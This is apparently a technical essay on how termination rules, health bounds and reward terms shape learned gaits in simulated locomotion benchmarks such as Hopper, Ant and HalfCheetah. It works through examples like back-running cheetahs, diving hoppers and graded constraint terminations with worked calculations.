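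Some researchers raised the minimum height instead. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) ended Ant episodes below 0.27 metres, and You and colleagues later used the same limit. *SafeExplorer* (2026) used 0.3 metres, and notes that this ends an episode sooner when the robot collapses. If the torso's radius is 0.25 metres, the standard limit wouldn't end the episode at all, because the torso's centre would still be above it. With either higher limit, an Ant can't rest its torso on the floor, but it can still lie upside down if it props itself up on its legs.

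A reward for staying upright is another possible remedy, but it has to outweigh the reward for any speed gained by moving upside down. Heess and colleagues gave their four-legged robot 0.05 points per step when upright and −0.05 when upside down. They also rewarded speed at one point per metre per second, so an inverted robot only had to go 0.1 metres per second faster to make up the difference. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* doubled the weight on staying upright, which raises the required gain to 0.2 metres per second.

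Christiano and colleagues got a stronger effect by telling human raters to prefer an Ant that was "standing upright", and to consider speed only if both Ants were upright or neither was. Ant then learned considerably better than it did from automated choices based on the standard reward. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the instruction, and add that the standard reward's bonus for staying upright was less useful. Given the geometry, the likely reason is that an Ant on its back gets the same bonus as one on its feet.

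### Loose and tight bounds

A bound can forbid a movement without affecting the best achievable score, if the best policy wouldn't have used that movement anyway. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, call such a constraint *loose*. Let $\Pi$ be the set of all policies and $\Pi^c$ the set of those that respect the constraint. The constraint is loose if

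$$\arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\right] \in \Pi^c$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $H$ is the length of the episode. In words, the policy with the highest expected return already respects the constraint, even when nothing forces it to. If that policy breaks the constraint, the constraint is *tight*. Sun and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a space containing lava. The lava changes the best route, so the rule against touching it is tight.

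They classify Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid as loose because they expect the best policy to learn to avoid falling by itself. This is plausible, but they don't test it on these bodies. They don't include Ant in the list.

Whether a bound is tight also depends on the reward. If the goal is a backflip, Hopper's angle bound is tight, because no policy can do one without violating it. Even with the standard reward, the answer depends on how a researcher removes the bounds. A fallen robot loses its alive bonus if termination is turned off but keeps it if the health ranges are made infinite, so a bound may be loose in the first case and tight in the second.

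Humanoid has the strongest case for a loose bound, at least with termination off. Ignoring differences in control cost, a Humanoid that crawls or rolls has to travel four metres per second faster than an upright one to make up for the lost alive bonus. With infinite height ranges, it keeps the alive bonus and the argument no longer works. The best policy is whichever gait covers the most ground for the least torque.

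Walker2d's angle bound is probably too loose to restrict running, since a runner needs to tilt far less than 57°. It is less clear whether the height bound is also loose. With termination off, a Walker2d that slides or tumbles along the floor only has to move one metre per second faster than an upright runner to earn the same reward.

Hopper's angle bound is the most doubtful of the three. It is loose only if the best unrestricted policy never leans past 11.5°, even for one step in 1,000. Leaning forward may well help Hopper accelerate or recover from a bad landing, and with termination off, it loses only one point for each step outside the bound. The best policy is also likely to exceed the bound at the end of an episode. The "photo finish" that Pardo and colleagues observed shows that Hopper will throw itself forward when the episode is about to end. With termination off, the best policy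 for a fixed time limit might start that lunge earlier and spend its last few steps outside the bounds.

Ant's minimum height is loose because practically no policy can violate it on flat ground. The one-metre ceiling could be tight, because if Ant travels fastest by galloping in long, high leaps, the ceiling forces it to use a flatter, slower gait.

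## HalfCheetah and Swimmer: no bounds, and running on the back

HalfCheetah and Swimmer have no health bounds, so they can take any posture for the full 1,000 steps. A HalfCheetah that flips over in the first second of its 50-second episode can still earn forward reward upside down for the remaining 49 seconds. Some trained cheetahs do move forward on their backs.

A HalfCheetah running on its back must have turned over after the episode began, because the simulator varies its starting torso angle by at most 0.1 radians (5.7°) either way, according to the Farama Foundation.

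### The reasons for having no bounds

Swimmer has no health bounds because it has no irrecoverable states, where a robot would be stuck for the rest of the episode. Duan and colleagues call it the simplest of their locomotion tasks for this reason, and contrast it with robots that "may fall down or flip over".

HalfCheetah can do both. Duan and colleagues give it no termination condition either, but they don't explain why.

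HalfCheetah may have no health bounds because of its shape. Hopper and Walker2d balance a tall torso on one or two legs, and a fall usually ends their gait. HalfCheetah has a level torso with a leg near each end, so it has less height to lose when it stumbles and can probably push itself up again, which would be a reason to let the episode continue.

A flip is harder for HalfCheetah to undo than for a real cat. A cat on its back can roll over sideways, but HalfCheetah can't leave its vertical plane, so it has to swing its torso end over end through half a turn. A robot strong enough to flip onto its back may also be strong enough to flip off it, but the program still has to learn a powerful, well-timed movement to do so.

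The Farama Foundation traces HalfCheetah to P. Wawrzyński's "A Cat-Like Robot Real-Time Learning to Run". The title names the intended gait, but Gymnasium's version doesn't enforce it. *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning*, a later paper, ended Ant's episodes after one second upside down but set no such rule for HalfCheetah.

### Swimmer's poor solutions

Swimmer cannot fall over or end up on its back, because it moves and turns only in a horizontal plane. A 180° turn leaves it facing backwards.

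It can still settle into a poor way of moving. In one such solution, Swimmer curls up and flails instead of swimming with a proper stroke, and its return is about 130. A step lasts 0.04 seconds and the control cost is negligible, so the distance covered is

$$130 \times 0.04 = 5.2 \text{ m}$$

in 40 seconds, or 13 centimetres per second. Better strokes exist. In early tests of the task, the standard algorithm TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization) averaged 214 points, or about 8.6 metres. PPO averaged 107, which is less than the flailing solution earns, so a respectable score on Swimmer doesn't prove that the robot has learned to swim.

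A health test wouldn't help Swimmer much. Swimmer has to bend its joints to move, so a limit tight enough to stop it curling up might also cut short a useful stroke. A limit on its heading would stop it turning round but still let it flail in a straight line. A flailing Swimmer is only slow, not stuck or damaged, and the forward reward already measures speed. The program has to explore more widely to find a better stroke.

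### How a cheetah ends up on its back

Alex Irpan, who worked at Google Brain, gives a first-hand example in his 2018 blog post *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*. He shows a video of a HalfCheetah, trained with the Normalized Advantage Function algorithm, that learned to move forward while lying on its back.

Irpan offers a "best guess" at how this came about, which the reward formula helps to explain:

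1. The program begins with random actions. A cheetah that stands still earns nothing and pays the control cost, while one that falls forward earns 20 points for every metre that its front tip travels. Falling is the better choice.
2. The algorithm makes rewarded actions more likely, so the robot soon falls forward in every episode.
3. From there, the program discovers that one hard push turns the fall into a backflip, which earns slightly more.
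4. The backflip becomes a habit too. The robot now spends most of each episode on its back, and most of the program's new experience comes from that position.
5. Some movements of the legs and torso push the inverted robot forward. The program learns to repeat them, because this is easier than learning to get up and run.

Irpan reports no experiment that confirms this sequence, but each step is plausible because it raises the reward a little and doesn't require the program to find a complete running gait by chance.

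The missing termination rule matters most in the last two steps. If HalfCheetah had Walker2d's angle limit of 57°, the episode would end partway through the backflip, and the program would never gather experience of moving upside down.

The 17 numbers in HalfCheetah's observation include the torso's angle, so the policy has the information needed to distinguish upright from upside down. But the reward for a given speed and torque is the same at any angle, and the program learns only from the observations and the reward. Irpan writes that people find the result silly because they can watch the robot from outside and already know that running on one's feet works better.

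### Why it doesn't turn back over

Getting up costs reward before it earns any. Suppose that an inverted cheetah slides along at a speed $v_{\text{back}}$ and needs 20 steps, or one second, to right itself. During that second it makes no progress, and afterwards it runs at a speed $v_{\text{up}}$. Ignoring control costs and the time limit, getting up has the higher value if

$$\gamma^{20}\, v_{\text{up}} > v_{\text{back}}$$

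With $\gamma = 0.99$, the left side is about $0.82\,v_{\text{up}}$, so the upright gait has to be at least 22% faster than the slide.

That is easy for a cheetah that can already run. If it slides at 2 metres per second and runs at 8, the value of staying down is 200 and the value of getting up is about 654. But a cheetah that has spent most of its training on its back hasn't learned to run. If it gets up and averages only 1 metre per second afterwards, the value of getting up is 82, less than half the value of staying down. The algorithm then makes getting up less likely, even though getting up and then running well would be a much better policy.

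The recorded torso angle may add to the difficulty because, as with Hopper's backflips, it doesn't reset after a full turn. If a cheetah flips onto its back and keeps turning in the same direction until it lands on its feet, the policy receives a very different angle than it did at the start and may not be able to use what it learned about standing or running. The cheetah avoids this problem only if it turns back the way it came.

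### A local optimum or a faster gait

Irpan describes running on the back as a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change improves even though a very different policy would score higher. He distinguishes this from *reward hacking*, which to him implies a clever solution that earns more reward than the one the designer intended. In his experience, poor local optima are much more common.

The classification is right only if upright running is faster. Irpan gives no return for his back-runner, so his example alone can't show which gait is faster, but good figures exist for cheetahs that run normally.

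Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, trained a policy on version 5 of HalfCheetah with TD3 (Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), another standard algorithm. The policy averaged 9,668 points over five episodes, and they describe its running as stable. They note that the original TD3 paper reported about 10,000.

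These returns can be converted into speeds because each step earns the speed in metres per second minus a control cost of at most 0.6. An average of 9.67 points per step therefore means an average speed between 9.7 and 10.3 metres per second. To earn more, an inverted cheetah would have to move faster than that, or nearly as fast with much less torque. This seems unlikely for a robot that slides or bounces on its torso, but it is a guess until someone measures how fast a cheetah can go on its back.

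Lower scores are harder to interpret. In 2017, four standard algorithms had average HalfCheetah scores ranging from about 1,250 to 5,000 points. A score at the bottom of that range could come from a slow upright run or a brisk slide on the back. Episode length doesn't distinguish the two because every HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps. In Hopper, by contrast, an episode of 60 steps shows that the robot has fallen.

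A regular rhythm isn't proof of upright running either. Yasui and colleagues sorted the 5,000 states from their test episodes into ten groups and found that the robot passed through them in a roughly repeating order. This fits a running gait, but a cheetah bouncing rhythmically on its back could also produce a repeating order.

Researchers could check posture directly from the torso angle $\phi$, measured from level. The robot is inverted whenever $\cos\phi < 0$, regardless of how many full turns it has made. Researchers could compute the fraction of inverted steps with one line of code and report it beside the return in a results table.

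Such a count would also show how common back-running is. Irpan's video shows it happening in a single run, which isn't enough to estimate a rate, and results on this task vary a good deal from run to run. He describes a HalfCheetah experiment with a sparser reward in which about a quarter of the runs earned almost nothing, although the runs differed only in their random seed. The returns alone don't show whether those robots were standing still, lying down or kicking in the air.

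### Rewarding a posture instead

Some researchers have controlled HalfCheetah's posture through the reward, without ending any episodes early. *FlowOpt Policy* (2026) does this for a planner, a program that chooses actions by simulating their consequences in advance. Leaving out the small cost for torque, the score for each step is

$$v - 3\phi^2 - 5\,\max(0,\,-0.3 - z)^2$$

where $v$ is the forward speed and $z$ is the torso's height relative to its normal resting height, in metres.

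The angle term does most of the work. A lean of 0.2 radians costs only 0.12 points, so the robot can pitch up and down as it runs. A cheetah flat on its back has an angle of about 3.14 radians and loses

$$3 \times 3.14^2 \approx 29.6$$

points per step. It would have to move almost 30 metres per second faster than a level cheetah to make up for this. The height term is weak by comparison: it applies only when the torso is more than 30 centimetres below its resting height, and 10 centimetres beyond that costs 0.05 points.

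As written, the formula also penalises a cheetah that has turned a complete somersault and landed on its feet. Its recorded angle is 6.28 radians, so it loses about 118 points per step unless the program converts the angle back to zero. Using the cosine of the angle instead would avoid this.

The reward can also produce several distinct gaits on the same body. *Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment* (2026) describes cheetahs trained with an extra reward for keeping the torso near a chosen height: about 0.5 metres for crawling, 0.6 for normal running and 0.7 for upright running. Other cheetahs received a reward for a particular torso angle within 0.2 radians of level, far from the 3.14 radians of an inverted cheetah.

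The same method could test whether back-running is slow. A researcher could reward one group of cheetahs for staying upside down, near 3.14 radians, and another for staying upright, near zero, then compare their top speeds. The inverted cheetahs would get plenty of practice in that position, so a low top speed would be better evidence that the gait is slow than one awkward run that training happened to produce.

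At least one publicly shared version of HalfCheetah subtracts points for extreme torso angles and a low torso, and ends the episode when the robot has clearly fallen or is sliding on its belly. A policy trained on it for 300,000 steps ran at about 7.5 metres per second in a test episode. A robot can therefore run fast under a posture rule, although this single result doesn't show whether the rule helped.

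### Exploiting the task or answering it

A cheetah that runs on its back satisfies the task as written, because the reward depends only on speed and torque. On this view, anyone who objects to the gait is relying on a requirement they never wrote down.

The argument for calling this gait an exploit is that it evidently isn't what people wanted. The Farama Foundation says the goal is to make the cheetah "run forward (right) as fast as possible", and sliding on one's back is not running in any ordinary sense. Irpan found his robot's gait funny but wrote that it "definitely isn't what I wanted".

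Both sides are right that the task leaves posture open, but on the present evidence, back-running is more likely a failure of training than an exploit of the reward. An exploit in Irpan's sense has to get more reward than the intended behaviour, and upright cheetahs now run at about 10 metres per second. A back-runner slower than that gets less reward, so a better algorithm with the same reward would replace it with an upright runner. A back-runner that reached 11 metres per second at a similar control cost would count as an exploit, because better training would then produce more back-runners.

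If upright running is indeed faster, a generous angle bound on HalfCheetah would be loose in Sun and colleagues' sense. It would matter only during training, by cutting off the route through the backflip. But copying Walker2d's rule unchanged would be risky, because HalfCheetah has no alive bonus, and a robot that loses points at every step can improve its return by ending the episode.

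## Why an early end works as a penalty

When a robot's expected future reward is positive, it loses that reward if the episode ends early. This is usually the case in Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. Their reward formulas subtract nothing for falling, so the only penalty is the lost future reward.

### What a fall costs

A fall lowers the learning program's target by removing the term $\gamma\,\hat{v}(s')$, the discounted value of the state $s'$ that Hopper would have reached by landing well.

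For a robot that would earn the same reward $r$ at every step from then on, that value is

$$r + \gamma r + \gamma^2 r + \cdots = \frac{r}{1-\gamma}$$

or 100 times the reward per step when $\gamma = 0.99$. The table applies this to some simple cases, ignoring the small costs for torque and contact.

| Robot | Behaviour | Reward per step | Value lost in a fall (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | standing still | 1 | 100 |
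| Hopper | hopping at 2 m/s | 3 | 300 |
| Humanoid | standing still | 5 | 500 |
| Humanoid | running at 2 m/s | 7.5 | 750 |

The 300 that Hopper loses is the reward it would have earned by continuing to hop, not a term in its reward function, so the loss grows as the robot gets faster. An explicit penalty stays the same however good the policy is. In rllab's task of swinging up a pole on a cart, for example, Duan and colleagues subtract 100 points if the cart strays too far from the centre.

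Most of the loss comes before the robot reaches the bound. If a Hopper that earns 3 per step has tipped too far to recover and will fall in ten steps, its value is already down to

$$3 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{10}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 29$$

The push that made the fall unavoidable lowered the score by about 270 points. This helps the learning program because that push is the action it needs to change. Once the fall is unavoidable, what the robot does makes little difference.

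The discount factor determines how far into the future lost rewards count toward the penalty. At 0.99, half of the lost value comes from the next 69 steps, which is about half a second for Hopper and three and a half seconds for Ant. Raising the factor to 0.999 would increase Hopper's loss from 300 points to 3,000.

The termination rule accounts for this loss only to the extent that the robot could have earned reward after falling. A fallen Hopper that lies still earns nothing, so it loses the same 300 points even with termination off. A Hopper that can slide along the floor at half a metre per second has a value of about 50 after falling, and the rule takes that away. If it could get up within 50 steps and hop on as before, the rule would take away about $0.99^{50} \times 300 \approx 182$ points.

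### The equivalent absorbing state

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, write the return from the final step, including the absorbing state that follows it, as

$$R_T = r_T + \frac{\gamma\,r_a}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_T$ is the last ordinary reward and $r_a$ is the reward for each step in the absorbing state. With $r_a = 0$, only $r_T$ is left, which is the target after termination.

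The absorbing state's reward of zero is a design choice, and other values give the robot different incentives. If Hopper's absorbing state gave a reward of 1 per step, the robot would get as much reward for falling as for standing still. *LOCU* (2026), which trains simulated legged robots under several constraints at once, holds the state and the reward fixed from a fall until the time limit so that termination doesn't confound its measurements. It discourages falling with separate limits on tilt and height. If Hopper's reward were held fixed in this way without such limits, a robot that fell during a fast lunge would keep receiving the lunge's reward until the time limit.

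The absorbing state also explains what the alive bonus does. Suppose that a robot collects a bonus $b$ on each of $T$ steps and then falls, and let $F$ be the discounted sum of its other rewards. Its return is

$$F + b\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma} = F + \frac{b}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^T\,\frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

The middle term on the right is the same for every policy, so it can't affect which policy is best. The bonus therefore acts only as a penalty of $b/(1-\gamma)$ at the moment of the fall. With no time limit and $\gamma = 0.99$, an alive bonus of 1 is equivalent to a penalty of 100 points, and Humanoid's bonus of 5 to a penalty of 500. Of the 300 points that a hopping robot stands to lose, 100 come from the bonus and 200 from the forward reward, which is the only part that grows with skill.

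*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version of this result. In its setting, adding a constant to every reward changes the objective by that constant times the probability of surviving to a randomly chosen step.

Kostrikov and colleagues showed that a robot can learn from a constant reward if the reward stops when it falls. They were studying imitation learning, in which a second network, the discriminator, scores how closely the robot's movement resembles an expert's, and a closer match earns more reward. In one test, they left the discriminator untrained and fixed its output at 0.5, so Hopper received about 0.69 points per step whatever it did, until it fell. It still reached about 1,000 points on the task's own reward, roughly a third of the expert's score. A Hopper that stands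 for a full episode also scores about 1,000, so this policy may have learned little more than to stay upright. But it had no reward for moving and no examples to copy.

Some recent software replaces the implicit penalty with an explicit one. Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues (2026), in *AGILE*, a set of tools for training humanoid robots, add the estimated value of the final state back into the reward, which makes termination neutral, and then subtract a fixed offset $\sigma$ if the robot fell:

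$$\hat{r}_T \leftarrow \hat{r}_T + \gamma\,V(x_T) - \sigma$$

The paper first rescales rewards to a common size, so the same offset of 5 works for all its tasks. It puts the offset's effect on the value at 500 points, the discounted total of a 5-point penalty at every step forever in an absorbing state. A fall is then always worse than continuing, even if the expected return is negative.

### Diving

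The implicit penalty is weak early in training. An agent that falls loses the value of continuing under the *current* policy, and that value is small if the policy always falls soon.

Duan and colleagues warn that Hopper may get stuck in a "local optimum of diving forward" before it learns a stable hop. Consider a policy that will topple after 20 steps if it tries to stand still. With the alive bonus of 1 per step, it collects

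$$\frac{1 - 0.99^{20}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 18$$

points. If it lunges forward at two metres per second instead, it earns 3 per step but falls after 15 steps, for a return of

$$3 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{15}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 42$$

The lunge is more than twice as good, even though it ends the episode sooner. It is the correct choice for the learning program, given what the policy can do so far.

Policies that keep the robot up for longer can earn more than the lunge. Standing still does so once the policy can keep it up for 55 steps, or 0.44 seconds, and hopping at one metre per second does so after 24 steps. But the program has to find these policies by making small changes to a dive, and many of those changes lower the return. If Hopper slows its lunge to 1.8 metres per second and stays up for one extra step, its return drops from 42.0 to 41.6. It needs two extra steps to raise its return.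 To stay up for much longer, it has to bring its foot forward in time to catch itself, and a half-learned catch may only slow the dive.

A larger alive bonus makes diving less attractive. For Humanoid, a 15-step lunge at two metres per second scores about 105 points, and standing passes that total after 24 steps. But the bonus may lead to a different local optimum, in which the robot stands still and never learns to walk. Duan and colleagues list both "staying at the origin" and slow diving among the local optima of their locomotion tasks.

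Duan and colleagues gave their Walker no alive bonus, so standing still earned nothing and a policy could earn more by lunging forward. When they trained it with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm, the final policies tended to jump forward and fall over. REINFORCE averaged 507 points on Walker over all of training, compared with 1,194 for TRPO, which limits how much the policy can change in each update. They also found that REINFORCE sometimes changed the policy sharply in one update, which may explain why it settled on a poor solution so quickly. Both algorithms had the same reward and termination rule, so whether a policy learns to lunge also depends on how the algorithm searches.

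A skilled robot may dive too if it receives the remaining time as input and the episode is about to end. With ten steps left, a Hopper that earns 3 points per step forfeits only about 29 points by falling, and on the last step it forfeits nothing. This explains the "photo finish" that Pardo and colleagues observed. They reduce the idea to a game with two states. The player can wait and earn nothing or jump and earn 1 point, but it loses a point on every step that remains after the jump. The best plan is to jump on the last step, and only a program that receives the remaining time can learn it.

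### When a time limit counts as a fall

A program that mistakes truncation for termination applies the penalty for falling to a robot that is still on its feet. The size of the resulting error depends on the length of the episodes. Suppose that Hopper never falls, earns 3 per step, and looks the same to the program at every step. With a time limit of $N$ steps, one step in $N$ appears to end in termination, and the estimated value settles at

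$$\hat{v} = \frac{3}{1 - \gamma\,(1 - 1/N)}$$

The correct value is 300. The estimate is 273 for episodes of 1,000 steps, 226 for 300 steps and 201 for 200 steps. At 200 steps, the program behaves as if the discount factor were 0.985 instead of 0.99, so it underestimates the reward lost in a real fall by a third.

The mistake does little harm at first, because an untrained robot falls long before the time limit. Pardo and colleagues saw this when they trained PPO on 19 Gym tasks, with ten random seeds each. On Walker2d and Humanoid, the standard program initially kept up with one that received the remaining time, then levelled off. They explain that a better policy reaches the time limit more often, so the program receives contradictory targets more often. With $\gamma = 1$, the contradictions are much larger, and the standard program often failed badly.

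Keeping the next state's value in the target at the time limit also helped. After training on 300-step episodes, PPO with this change did significantly better than standard PPO on Hopper and Walker2d in test runs of up to a million steps.

The error can also spread through stored experience, because many algorithms keep old steps in a *replay buffer* and learn from them repeatedly. In a simple grid-world task with a limit of 200 steps, Pardo and colleagues found that larger buffers made learning much worse when the program mishandled time limits. After the correction, buffer size hardly mattered.

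A program that adds up actual rewards, without estimating the value of the last state, can reduce the error by letting the robot run on past the nominal limit. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds what is still missing after $n$ extra steps by

$$\frac{\gamma^n\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step. If Hopper earns at most 3 per step, 459 extra steps bring the error below 3 points.

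Current robotics work often explicitly distinguishes time-outs from failures. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), which trains a robot to cross obstacles, marks the end of a full-length episode as a time-out.

### Constraints as Terminations: a graded penalty

The health bounds are all or nothing. A Hopper that leans 11.4° can still earn all its future reward, but one that leans 11.6° loses all of it because the episode ends. A graded rule would take away more future reward for larger violations.

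*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) ends an episode by setting the discount factor to zero for the final step instead of adding an absorbing state, which gives the same return. The discount for that step could also be small but not zero, which White calls soft termination. In her example, a taxi picks up a passenger and then has to drive on, and turning carries an extra penalty. With a discount of zero at the pickup, the learned route doesn't account for which way the taxi will be facing when it leaves, and the trip scores −8. With a discount of 0.1, the taxi arrives facing a better way, and the trip scores −7.7.

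Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for Constraints as Terminations, apply a similar idea to the limits of a walking robot. At every step, they compute a termination probability $\delta$ from how badly the robot is violating its constraints, and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\left(\prod_{k=0}^{t}\gamma\,(1-\delta_k)\right) r_t\right]$$

A violation at one step therefore scales down the reward for that step and all later ones. The simulation itself doesn't stop, so the robot can practise recovering. The formula for the probability is

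$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i^{\max}\,\operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\,0,\,1\right)$$

Here $c_i^+$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, and $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent violation of that limit. The ratio, clipped to between 0 and 1, measures how severe the violation is relative to recent ones. The setting $p_i^{\max}$ is the highest termination probability that limit $i$ can cause.

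As an illustration, take Hopper's angle limit of 0.2 radians, with $p^{\max} = 0.25$ and a largest recent violation of 0.4 radians. A lean of 0.3 radians exceeds the limit by 0.1, so

$$\delta = 0.25 \times \frac{0.1}{0.4} = 0.0625$$

If the robot's value is 300, that step lowers it by about 19 points, whereas Gymnasium's rule would reduce it to zero. The largest violations shrink as training improves the policy. Once they are down to 0.1 radians, the same lean lowers the value by 75 points.

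Continuing violations reduce the value far more. A Hopper that earns 3 per step has a value of 48 if $\delta = 0.05$ on every step, and below 9 if $\delta = 0.25$.

Chane-Sane and colleagues trained Solo-12, a light four-legged robot with 12 joints, under more than 60 constraints. They set $p^{\max}$ to 1 for knee or body collisions and for excessive foot forces. For the other limits, such as joint torque and speed, $p^{\max}$ rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. In simulation on flat ground, the policy scored 683 points and exceeded the torque limit on 0.5% of steps. A competing method for constrained learning scored 593 and exceeded the limit on 8% of steps.

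An all-or-nothing version, modelled on the early-termination method of Sun and colleagues, scored zero. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that an untrained robot always violates some constraint, so it never receives a reward to learn from. This is likely with so many constraints. If each of 60 constraints held on 95% of steps, independently of the others, all 60 would hold on fewer than 5%. Hopper has only a few health tests and starts well inside them, so the same kind of rule works there.

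A real Solo-12 then ran the policies on four obstacles, with ten attempts per obstacle for each of four training runs. The platform was about as high as the robot's body.

| Training method | Front stairs | Sideways stairs | Slope | Platform | Average | Time over torque limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for following the commanded speed | 100% | 42.5% | 97.5% | 77.5% | 79.4% | 0.5% |
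| Commanded speed as a constraint | 97.5% | 85% | 95% | 85% | 90.6% | 1.7% |
| Posture and gait limits always on | 50% | 40% | 30% | 17.5% | 34.4% | 3.7% |

In the last row, one of the posture limits keeps the body within 0.1 radians (5.7°) of level, half the lean allowed for Hopper's torso. The robot did much better when this limit applied only on flat ground than when it applied everywhere, because it has to tilt its body to climb stairs or a platform. The same limit can therefore allow the movements a robot needs on one terrain and rule them out on another. Gym's robots run on flat ground, so their fixed limits avoid this problem.

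Researchers have since used the method on other machines. *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to a legged robot with an arm. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) applies it to a spacecraft that catches tumbling objects. *LoComposition* (2026) uses constraints on a four-legged robot only as operating limits, without prescribing a gait.

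The spacecraft paper notes that researchers can add constraints without retuning the others, because $\delta$ depends only on the worst violation. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out the drawback that a robot that breaks several limits at once is penalised no more than if it broke only the worst one. It also warns that the best policy may keep violating a soft limit slightly if this earns enough extra reward. For example, if a forward lean gave Hopper $\delta = 0.001$ on every step, the lean would be worthwhile if it raised the reward per step by more than about 10%, whereas a hard termination rule would end the episode at the first violation.

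Milosevic and colleagues add the violations together instead of taking the largest. The chance of continuing after each step is

$$\alpha = \exp\left(-\lambda \sum_i c_i\right)$$

where $c_i$ is the size of violation $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the strictness. They tested this on a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles, with limits on speed, joint torque, muscle use and the force of each footfall. It matched the best gait realism of an established method, and reached its own peak after 21 million steps, compared with 90 million. The reward was 1 minus a cost for effort, so the robot had an alive bonus of 1 built in and a reason to stay within its limits.

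## When ending early pays: negative rewards

Termination replaces all later rewards with zero, so a Hopper that would otherwise have earned another 300 points loses those 300. But if a robot would otherwise have lost 30 points, ending early raises its total by 30, and a learning algorithm will make the movements that led to termination more likely.

### The sign condition

If two actions earn the same immediate reward and only one of them ends the episode, their targets differ only by $\gamma V(s')$. Ending the episode is therefore better exactly when

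$$V(s') < 0$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of the state that the robot would otherwise have reached. The condition concerns the discounted total, so a robot may lose points on the next fifty steps and still do better by continuing. It also concerns the current policy. A robot that hasn't yet learned to earn reward can have a negative value in a state from which a better policy would collect thousands of points.

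Whether a reward is positive or negative depends partly on an arbitrary choice of zero. The table gives the undiscounted returns of the diving Hopper from the previous section, which earns 3 per step and falls after 15 steps, and of a Hopper that stands still for a whole episode.

| Policy | Steps | Standard reward | 1 less per step | 2 less per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diving | 15 | 45 | 30 | 15 |
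| Standing still | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward changes the return of a $T$-step episode by $cT$. The longer episode therefore gains or loses more, and the order of these two policies reverses once $c$ is below

$$-\frac{1000 - 45}{1000 - 15} \approx -0.97$$

Removing Hopper's alive bonus, which amounts to $c = -1$ for a healthy robot, is just enough.

This effect does not occur in HalfCheetah or Swimmer, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps. Adding a constant to the reward at each step changes every return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

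### Rewards under random torques

At the start of training, a policy's torques are close to random. Suppose that each motor's torque is equally likely to take any value between $-m$ and $m$. Its average square is then $m^2/3$, and a healthy robot with $n$ motors, alive bonus $b$ and control weight $w$ receives on average

$$b - \frac{w\,n\,m^2}{3}$$

per step, leaving out movement and contact. The next table applies this to the version 5 defaults. Its last column is the value with $\gamma = 0.99$ if the robot stayed healthy and kept moving at random forever.

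| Robot | Control cost | Alive bonus | Reward per step | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.001 | 1 | +0.999 | +100 |
| Walker2d | 0.002 | 1 | +0.998 | +100 |
| Humanoid | 0.09 | 5 | +4.91 | +491 |
| Ant | 1.33 | 1 | −0.33 | −33 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.2 | none | −0.2 | −20 |
| Swimmer | 0.00007 | none | −0.00007 | −0.007 |

In Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, staying up increases the total reward from the first step of training, because the alive bonus is far larger than the control cost. Ant is the only robot that has a negative average reward and can also end its episode early.

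Ant's average may be even lower in practice. Many learning programs, including most of those that Duan and colleagues tested, draw each torque from a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 1 and torques clipped to the allowed range, Ant's control cost is about 2.06 per step and its reward is about −1.06.

Even so, ending the episode early gains little reward in Ant. The robot has to lift its torso above one metre to do so, because a torso resting on the floor after a fall still counts as healthy. A leap needs large torques, and five steps at full torque would reduce the return by 15 points, even with the alive bonus.

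Ant gains much more by using less torque than by ending the episode. Its reward breaks even when the root-mean-square torque per motor is 0.5. Uniformly random torques give 0.58, so shrinking their range from ±1 to ±0.87 is enough to break even. An Ant that switches its motors off sinks to the floor and collects nearly the full bonus of 1 per step, for a value close to 100, while ending the episode is worth zero. Ant is therefore more likely to learn from the negative reward to keep still than to leap out of bounds, provided that the algorithm can reduce the randomness of its torques.

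A randomly moving HalfCheetah loses 0.2 points per step and has no way to end the episode. With Walker2d's angle limit, it could end the episode by tipping over and avoid losing up to 20 points. Until it learned to move forward, it would have no reason to stay upright, because even a motionless cheetah would earn zero, the same as after the episode ended.

### How rllab's tasks handled the sign

Rllab, the collection that preceded Gym, has tasks with positive and negative rewards. The supplement to the paper by Duan and colleagues lists each task's reward and termination rule.

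| Task | Reward per step | What ends the episode early | Effect of an early end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole balancing | close to 10 | the pole tips or the cart strays | large loss |
| Mountain car | height minus 1 | the car reaches the target | gain, as intended |
| Acrobot swing-up | minus the distance to the target | nothing | none possible |
| Cart-pole swing-up | between −1 and 1 | the cart strays | penalty of 100 |
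| Walker | forward speed minus control cost | the robot falls | depends on its speed |

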